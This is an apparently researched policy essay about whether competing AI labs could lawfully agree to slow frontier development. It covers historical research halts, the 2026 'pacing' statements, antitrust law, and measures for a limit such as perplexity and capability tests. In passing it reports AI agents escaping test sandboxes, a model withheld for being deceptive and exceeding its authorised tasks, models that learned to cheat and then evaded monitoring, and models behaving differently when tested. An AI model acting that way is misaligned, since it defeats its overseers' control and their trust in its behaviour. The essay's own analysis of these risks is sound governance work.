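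The delay gave OpenAI time to study the risks. In a survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 and that of the version half its size at 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that the last increase in size added little. Outside researchers found that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 for their own purposes, but OpenAI saw minimal evidence of actual misuse. It's therefore hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm.

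The practice spread only partly. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI adopted similar staged releases. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Developers of the most capable models have more often kept the weights private and sold access, which limits copying but also serves their commercial interests. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to give Claude Mythos only to selected organisations at first is closer to what OpenAI did with GPT-2.

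### The halts compared

| Case | Groups able to do the work | Commercial stakes | Ease of detection | Funders' leverage | Length | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Two on the key experiment | Hopes for nuclear power | Easy once published | Little | A few weeks | The French published |
| Fission, 1940 | Several in the US | Low | Easy, as editors saw the papers | Little, but journals had a lot | Until wartime secrecy | The government took over |
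| Recombinant DNA | Several, with more starting | Low at first | Hard before publication | Strong | 7 months to Asilomar, 23 to the NIH rules | Safety rules replaced it |
| H5N1 | A few | Low | Hard before publication | Strong | One year | The signers judged its aims met |
| Genome editing | Many | Low, now growing | Hard | Weak | Three years until the known breach | Still in force |
| Mirror bacteria | None yet | Low | Untested | Strong | Two years so far | Still in force |
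| GPT-2 | More than five besides OpenAI | Modest | Easy for published copies | None over rivals | Nine months | OpenAI saw little misuse, and others had copies |

### Could AI developers do the same?

The argument from these cases to AI usually runs like this:

1. Scientists have stopped dangerous work by agreement.
2. They kept to the agreement even when a rival could have got ahead.
3. AI developers are in a similar position.
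4. So AI developers could stop by agreement too.

In 1974 and 2012, biologists stopped experiments they wanted to do, which refutes the claim that researchers always do whatever they can. The case of the physicists in 1940 is weaker evidence, because they only withheld papers and continued the research.

There is much less evidence that the scientists would have kept to a halt while a rival got ahead. In 1939 a single rival was enough to end the attempt. In 1974 everyone stopped together and expected a meeting within months. The H5N1 pause included both leading teams, and when Fouchier was about to resume without Kawaoka, American funding rules, rather than the agreement, held Kawaoka back.

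Only a handful of labs can train the most capable AI models, and this small number helps agreement, as it did among the scientists. But a biologist gets little credit for a discovery nobody hears about, whereas an AI company can profit from a secret model by using it to write code or design the next one. The costs also differ. Szilard thought even young physicists should get extra pay for not publishing, while an AI company that stops training still has to pay for its chips and may lose its customers. A lab can pause on its own for a while, as OpenAI did with some training in September 2026, but that doesn't show that its rivals would.

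The biologists also gave up only a few kinds of experiment and carried on with the rest of their research. A ban on letting AI systems redesign themselves without human review would resemble the 1974 moratorium more than a halt to all frontier training would, since labs could keep selling their existing models.

Pressure from funders and journals probably explains why some halts lasted, but it explains less about how they began. The NIH could have cut off a biologist's grants, and editors could have rejected a physicist's papers, so even a narrow halt is open to the objection that the scientists were never really free to refuse. AI companies, by contrast, depend on revenue and on money from investors who want them to win, and they can announce a model on their own websites. But Berg's committee couldn't punish anyone, and scientists themselves asked the NIH to create an advisory body. Breit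 had no legal power over the journals. In 1939 British journals were expected to help, but Szilard's plan relied on authors to request a delay, and Joliot-Curie didn't want one. Outside leverage seems to have been most useful after the leading researchers had already accepted that the danger was real.

AI companies also depend on chipmakers, cloud providers and investors, who could in principle refuse to supply or fund a lab that broke a halt. But these businesses make money from the race. A chipmaker loses sales when a lab stops training, whereas the NIH lost no revenue when a flu experiment stopped.

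## Agreeing with rivals to slow down: the attempt of 2026 and competition law

On 12 September 2026 the leaders of four competing AI labs said, within nine hours of one another, that the industry should slow down. This is the closest AI has come to a moratorium like the biologists' in 1974. Unlike the biologists, though, the labs faced a legal problem, because American law may treat competitors that agree to produce less as a cartel.

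### From the July statement to Amodei's plan

In an earlier appeal, in 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked every lab to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

By June 2026 Anthropic had written that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and each could verify that the others had. This is close to a conditional commitment, but weaker, because Anthropic said only that it expected to do this.

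In July, employees of the labs published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures. *Pacing* means slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

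Nobody who signed *Pacing the Frontier* promised to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped to create common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Such common knowledge has some value if the labs are in a stag hunt. Schulman also wanted labs to start designing the coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. The statement had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed but warned that pacing would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

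Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, turned the idea into a plan. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was helping to build its own successors. And the summer's escapes by AI agents had convinced him that more capable agents could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators continuing access to its work. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
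2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that parts of this were legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic thus committed unilaterally to the step that would slow it least, while the steps that might make it lose a lead depended on other people.

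According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei published at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of the replies Berkowitz quotes specified a date, a limit or a model that its author would hold back.

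Amodei wrote that labs in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers, or those developers would pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. To gain that much time, the labs would need either a lead of at least a year or the third step. Suppose American labs are six months ahead and drop to half speed while Chinese labs carry on as before. The lead lasts a year, and by then the American labs are six months behind where they would have been. At three-quarters speed the lead lasts two years, but the total delay is still six months.

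### From September to the essays of 30 November

OpenAI's leaders had been moving the same way. *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that on 9 September the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said labs might need to slow down as AI did more of the research and monitoring became less reliable. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published nine days after Altman's endorsement, called for common measurements and incident reports but still listed an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI argues that it can use such a system to work on alignment, but the July signatories wanted tools to pace automated research.

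OpenAI then announced on 25 September that it was pausing some of its own work, after an agent got out of its *sandbox*, a sealed-off test environment, the weekend before. It had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades from the summer had proved insufficient. According to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with outside tools. It also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one in which the escape happened. ChatGPT and the service for outside programmers kept running.

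Three days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

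On 29 September several of the same companies signed the White House Accord, which sets no limit on speed. Discussions about pacing continued separately. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that in October Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed. It predicted that OpenAI would soon discover how hard it was to get every frontier developer to agree. The same month, OpenAI said in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that pacing should combine collective action by labs with government measures that change labs' incentives, and promised concrete proposals "soon".

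Both companies published proposals on 30 November. Amodei (2026) wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* mainly for legislators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on capability limits, which a developer could exceed only after showing that its safeguards were adequate. Eleven weeks after the endorsements, the labs had still not announced an agreement.

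### What each company gave up

The table leaves out the pledges that other sections cover.

| Company | What its leader said | What it did | What it went on selling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Labs must slow down, and it would act alone on evaluators | Promised evaluators access, moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability, paused non-essential training | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, new in November |
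| OpenAI | The industry needs to pace itself | Paused some training twice, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, put off its stock market listing | GPT-6.2 Astra, new in November |
| Google DeepMind | The direction is correct | Announced no slowdown | Gemini 4 |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei is right | Announced no slowdown | Grok |

OpenAI gave up the most. According to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. But the sacrifice was limited. If GPT-6.2 replaced GPT-6.1, customers waited about a month longer than planned. Both pauses also followed escapes by OpenAI's own agents, so the company might have stopped even if Amodei had written nothing.

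The same doubt applies to Anthropic. 北京商报 describes the transfer of engineers and the pause in non-essential training as corrective measures after Claude models escaped from outside tests, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic wants to slow down with others. The public evidence about Google suggests that it does not want to slow down. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google credited the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment.

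No lab announced that it had slowed down because a rival had, or that it would speed up again if a rival didn't follow. The events of 2026 therefore tested whether labs would restrain themselves after an accident, not whether an agreement between rivals would hold.

### Three criticisms of the companies

On the night of the endorsements, David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace frontier AI development voluntarily, without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the whole thing was an election stunt or an attempt at *regulatory capture*, in which an industry gains an advantage by bending the rules meant to restrain it.

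It was reasonable to ask for action, and two weeks later OpenAI could point to some. Altman had also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. But Sacks's test is too strict for a lab with careless rivals. Anthropic had argued in June that a pause by one lab would do little except change who was in front. And if the labs had answered Sacks by slowing down together, they would have taken on a legal risk that the government could have removed.

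In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf, who studies the manifestos of technology executives, objects to letting companies set the pace at all (Karpf 2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since Anthropic was winning the race and still preparing to list on the stock market. He argues that Amodei wants governments to impose Anthropic's existing practices on everyone, and that Anthropic will revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. In February, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which supports this prediction. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can restrain a lab unless a government requires the lab to admit them.

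Amodei's plan partly answers this. He asked governments to make evaluators compulsory for other labs, said that the second step needed government support, and left the third step to governments. So he and Karpf disagree less about whether the state should act than about who should write the rules. Karpf would rather have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, make companies pay for the harm their products do. That could work well for ordinary harms, but it is a poor remedy for a catastrophe because the agency would act after the damage and the company might be unable to pay for it.

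Karpf's argument about who benefits is stronger. If every lab slows down equally, they stay in the same order, which suits the leader. Amodei himself presents it as an advantage that labs could gain time without giving up their commercial position. This gives rivals good reason to be suspicious of the terms, but it would also make an equal slowdown easier for the leader to keep to.

Several critics have accused AI companies of regulatory capture. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an exemption from competition law. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In October the Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls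 AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

Trump made nearly the opposite complaint in September, when he questioned why industry leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them. Both complaints could be partly true. Suppose a safety rule costs each developer $50 million a year. That is half a percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but a quarter of revenue for one that takes in $200 million. The rule hurts the large company but may drive the small one out of the market. Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California did with its heaviest duties. The July signatories also included senior people from Meta and Thinking Machines, which would gain little from rules that locked in the leaders, and this weakens the earlier complaint somewhat.

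The scope of the companies' requests also matters. Amodei wanted the government to mediate talks between labs or else "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By October, Law360 was reporting that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Someone could reasonably support the waiver but oppose the exemption.

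### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, protects customers from companies that agree not to compete. The main American law on such agreements is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade".

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. If three bakeries jointly paid for a laboratory to test their flour, a court would probably allow it, because customers would get safer bread and could still choose between the bakeries. A few kinds of agreement are *illegal per se*, which means that a court condemns them without considering any justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. If the same bakeries agreed to bake a third less bread, a court would condemn the agreement even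 if they had a good reason for it.

A joint pause looks a lot like an output limit, because competitors agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead doubts that a court would accept safety as a defence, even if it applied the rule of reason. He cites a 1978 Supreme Court case about a society of engineers that forbade its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court called this argument a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition produces better results. An AI lab could reply that the people at risk from its models are mostly not its customers, so competition for customers doesn't protect them. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to that argument, but few companies would want to test it in court.

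The US Justice Department has also treated an agreement to slow innovation as an offence. In 1969 it sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. The case shows why officials are wary of rivals who agree on the pace of technology, because such an agreement could delay safer products.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the labs six days after Amodei's essay, arguing that the companies agreed to slow down and so made their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They say the coordination began with the July statement and mostly took place on 12 September. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking for regulation or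 an exemption.

On the public evidence, the suit looks weak. Section 1 requires an agreement, and US courts generally require more evidence of one than rivals saying or doing similar things. The four leaders publicly endorsed a direction but set no terms. If Sacks was right that their words were empty, the subscribers have little to sue over. The labs would face much more legal risk if they wrote down a limit, told each other when a model failed a test, checked compliance and punished breaches. This kind of promise needs those features to work, but Felstead points out that they would also prove to a court that an agreement existed and what its terms were.

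A company's lawyers might advise against even a defensible agreement because a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times the loss. Suppose a joint delay keeps a feature worth $5 from each of ten million subscribers. They would lose $50 million in total, but if they sued and won, the labs would owe them $150 million, possibly after years in court.

### Five agreements in order of legal risk

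The table applies Felstead's distinctions to five agreements that labs might make, from safest to riskiest. No court seems to have ruled on any such agreement between AI labs.

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would make it riskier |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Rule of reason, low risk | Mentioning prices, customers or release dates |
| Use common tests | Rule of reason, fairly low risk | Designing tests that only large labs can afford |
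| Release only models that meet a shared standard | Uncertain | Giving rivals a say in whether a model passes |
| Delay releases together | High risk, possibly illegal per se | Having no trigger or end date |
| Cap everyone's training | Highest risk, probably illegal per se | Dividing the total between labs |

Labs already do some of the first two. Members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about flaws, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that the two companies tested only models already on the market, perhaps because work on unreleased ones would have attracted regulators' attention. That made the tests less useful, since faults are best found before release.

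A shared release standard falls in the middle because each lab still competes to meet it. If Lab A's model passes in March and Lab B's fails, A can sell its model while B fixes its own. Under a joint delay, B's failure may also stop A, so A's customers would have to wait for a model that had already passed.

The order of the last two is debatable. A delay withholds finished products from customers, while a cap on training only limits what goes into making them. But a delay that begins when a model fails a test and ends when someone fixes the fault is obviously connected to safety, whereas a permanent cap looks more like a cartel's quota.

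Labs could lower the legal risk of a joint delay by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement. It doesn't remove the risk, though, because one lab's failed test would still hold back another's product.

The agreements that carry the least legal risk also do the least to slow labs down. For example, a lab can share all its safety findings and still release its next model on schedule.

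### Guidance, letters and exemptions

Officials could make the law clearer without changing it. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors but withdrew them in December 2024. Ferguson, who later became the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines in 2026, and several of the responses asked for protection for AI safety work. In new guidelines, the agencies could explain when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. The guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, so the subscribers could still have sued.

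A *business review letter* is more specific. Companies describe a planned agreement to the Justice Department, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. This suits an unusual agreement among a few labs, but they would have to settle the terms first, and a slow reply would be of little use when new models appear every few months. Officials can reply quickly if they want to. In March 2020 the agencies promised to answer requests about pandemic work within seven days of getting the information they needed.

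Congress could go further in three ways:

- It could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. That law guarantees the rule of reason for joint research and limits damages to the actual loss for ventures that register with the agencies, but it doesn't cover limits on output. Felstead suggests adding limits tied to a specific danger, for a fixed time and subject to review.
- It could copy the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts companies that exchange warnings about cyber threats. A similar exemption for AI would protect the sharing of safety findings but not a joint delay.
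- It could order labs to stop at stated thresholds. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with anyone, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear, but this would also create the enforcer that the labs lack.

Most antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance or review letters. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought agencies should not weigh safety against competition at all. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, goes further than most of them, arguing in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about the first two rows of the table, but guidance seems too weak for the last two, where the labs'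 main worry would be private lawsuits.

In early December 2026, competition law was still an obstacle to a joint slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, but Congress had not enacted one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The antitrust agencies don't appear to have issued guidance or a review letter on a joint slowdown either.

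### European law

Even with an American exemption, labs that sell in Europe would have to obey EU competition law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements that restrict competition, including ones that limit production or technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover.

European law has a more explicit exemption than American law. An agreement is lawful if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in place. The companies must prove all four. A joint delay of three months after a failed test might qualify, but a permanent cap on training would be hard to justify under the third condition. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a separate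 regulation automatically protects some joint research. It generally doesn't protect agreements to limit output. The AI Act also requires some of what labs would otherwise have to agree among themselves to do.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though all three had the technology to do it. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the others. Labs that write a shared safety standard should therefore make it a minimum and leave every signer free to be more careful.

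## Choosing a limit that rival labs can measure alike

Labs that find a lawful way to slow down together still have to agree on what counts as reaching the limit. If the limit were "no dangerously capable models", each lab would decide for itself what that means. Any measurement they choose has to mean the same thing in every lab, or one lab could comply with a stronger model than the one that put its rival over the limit. It should also be hard to fake and related to danger, since capping a harmless quantity costs money and protects nobody. Labs need the measurement before they exceed the limit, because thieves can steal a finished model and the model may escape.

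No proposed measure does well on all four counts. *Perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text, got the most attention in late 2026.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, it is trained to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. It gives every possible token a probability, and its *loss* is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right one. The loss is zero if the model gave that token a probability of 1, and it rises as the probability falls.

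Suppose a model gave the next three tokens of a program probabilities of 50, 80 and 10 percent. The losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average, 1.07, is the *log-perplexity*. Perplexity is e to the power of 1.07, or about 2.9, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice between 2.9 equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better, and researchers measure them on text they kept out of training, so that the model can't score well by memorising it.

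### OpenAI's common limits

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict, or equivalently compress, a huge body of data. He therefore wants labs to compare their models by perplexity and base safety standards on it. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity since at least 2019 and has measured it on its own unpublished code since GPT-3.5. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures.

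| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | A model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further "transformative capabilities", which Pachocki expects but can't identify |

Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would promise not to cross a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for watching a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They would then set the next limit. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, points out that Pachocki's essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be or when it should start.

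A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Perplexity is poorly suited to setting such limits because no point on its scale corresponds to human ability. A loss of 0.70 shows that a model is ahead of one at 0.76, but not how either compares with a human scientist.

Perplexity does give labs an early warning, because they can measure it throughout pretraining and stop on the day the model reaches the limit. A promise to stop at 0.70 might also require OpenAI to give something up much sooner than most safety promises have. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that OpenAI's curve hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell steeply. If the loss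 dropped from about 0.9 to 0.76 in roughly a year, OpenAI could reach 0.70 about six months after that.

The steep part of the curve may be less reliable than it looks. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

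*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Pachocki's essay names four problems with its own proposal. The score is hard to compare across labs, it doesn't correspond to any test of a particular danger, it ignores progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. The loss can't reach zero because some text is unpredictable, such as a name that a programmer picked on a whim. A model at 0.70 has little left to gain if the lowest possible loss is 0.65, but much more if it is 0.40.

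The weakest point of a limit on loss is its link to danger. Lower loss has gone with greater ability, but as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Labs would be choosing a limit without knowing what models beyond it could do. This uncertainty is a reason to set the limit cautiously, but it will also make the limit harder to defend to a lab that is losing money because of it.

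### What perplexity misses

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a pretraining score can't measure what a model learns later, in reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's own index, which combines many tests into one number.

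| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show a smaller mismatch between loss and score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

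Kaplan also objects that a lab could shift its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, and that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, a model learns whatever earns a reward, including cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Sina Finance commentary, cites 2025 Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring.

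Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight models that reason before answering, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 percent as fast as the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If the same is true of the frontier labs, a year under the cap would bring at least six months' worth of progress at the current speed. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over. Under a real cap, labs would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning, which could raise the figure. The figure could also fall if reinforcement learning soon needs better pretrained models, but Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that existing ones are already good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

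The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", and Kaplan offers to share data and suggests what the other measurements could be: a model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are much closer to what worries both companies, but labs have less practice measuring them.

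### Making the numbers comparable

Suppose two labs test their models on the same 1,000 characters of code, but Lab B's model cuts text into smaller tokens.

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 330 |
| Average loss per token | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Total loss | 200 nats | 205 nats |
| Loss per character | 0.200 | 0.205 |

(A *nat* is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.) Lab B's model looks far better per token, because the second half of a word is easy to guess once a model has seen the first, but it is slightly worse over the whole passage. Davidmanheim (2026) raised this problem in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, on the day of Pachocki's essay. He noted that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this wasn't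 hard. They are right about the arithmetic, since labs only have to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

Dividing by characters doesn't help if the labs test on different text, and OpenAI and Anthropic currently each use their own private code. If lab A's model scores 0.200 per character on A's code and lab B's scores 0.205 on B's, the gap could mean that A has the better model or that A's programmers write more repetitive code, and nobody outside the labs can tell which.

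Kaplan concludes that labs can compare only the slopes of their curves, but even that comparison is unreliable. Suppose labs A and B both reduce their loss on difficult code by 0.10 per token. If all of A's test set is difficult but half of B's consists of routine lines that any model predicts perfectly, A's average loss falls by 0.10 and B's by only 0.05, so B would seem to be progressing half as fast as A.

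As a partial fix, both labs could run the same open-weight model on their private code and publish its scores. If that model scored 0.30 per character on A's code and 0.36 on B's, B's code would be about 20 percent harder. B's score of 0.205 would then convert to about 0.171 on A's scale, which would put B ahead. The conversion might not hold for much stronger models, though, because different things are difficult for them.

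A shared test set would be better, and Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could make one quite easily. It would have to stay secret, or at least be new each time, because a lab under a cap might want to find out which passages to do badly on, even though it wouldn't want to lower its loss by training on the test. Verification includes the question of who should hold the text and run the test.

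Pachocki admits that publishing the scores shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes close rivals take more risks. It also makes bargaining harder, because each lab can now estimate how a perplexity limit would affect it compared with a limit on something else, and argue for whichever suits it best.

### Counting computing operations

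California's law already counts the operations used in training. An operation is much the same in every lab, and a lab knows roughly how many it will use before it starts, so compute is easier than perplexity to compare across labs and to predict before training.

However, the link between training compute and danger weakens every year. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. If efficiency doubled every year, a lab that stayed at 10^26 operations could, after three years, train a model that would have needed eight times as many at the start. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that most planned laws assumed stronger models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to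 models that reason for longer when they answer. A training threshold doesn't count the computing used for that reasoning.

A cap on all the computing a lab may spend on AI research would cover more than a limit on models. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, ranks compute caps first among ways to slow down. He argues that a limit on models lets a lab keep discovering better methods until it can use them. But under a cap on research computing, someone has to decide which work counts as research, and those decisions are much less uniform than counts of operations.

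### Testing for dangerous abilities

The most direct approach is to test for the danger itself. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a simulated attack in which novices carry out the main steps of making a biological weapon, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. If 10 percent succeed alone and 40 percent succeed with the model, a lab can see at once why it should stop, which it could not see from a loss figure.

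These readings are available only after someone has trained the model, and they cover only dangers people have thought of. Pachocki worries that labs may not be testing for what appears in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. Models are also getting better at recognising tests, so they may behave differently during them.

Another problem with using tests as a limit is that a lab needs a test the model fails to show that the model is under the line. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that such tests are becoming scarce. Once a model passes every test, the lab can no longer rule out the danger, and it can't tell whether the model is just over the line or far beyond it. A cautious agreement could treat this as a reason to stop, but labs would then be stopping because of a shortage of tests, and they would be under intense pressure to declare some new test good enough.

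### Combining tests into an index

An index avoids dependence on any single test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, the public score that Ivanov used. The method assigns each model an ability and each test a difficulty, and adjusts both to fit the observed results as closely as possible. It can then place two models that took different tests on the same scale, provided enough other models' results link the tests. Unlike perplexity, the index reflects gains from reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues also found that the method could detect sudden accelerations in AI progress.

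Anthropic's index uses the same method, but according to *Epoch AI*, it relies mostly on internal tests, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. So Google couldn't apply a cap of 150 on Anthropic's scale to its own models. Labs could fix this by agreeing on a list of tests. A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. A model with modest general ability that was trained to be superb at breaking into computers might stay well under the cap. So an index can supplement tests of particular dangers but can't replace them.

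### Waiting before a model builds its successor

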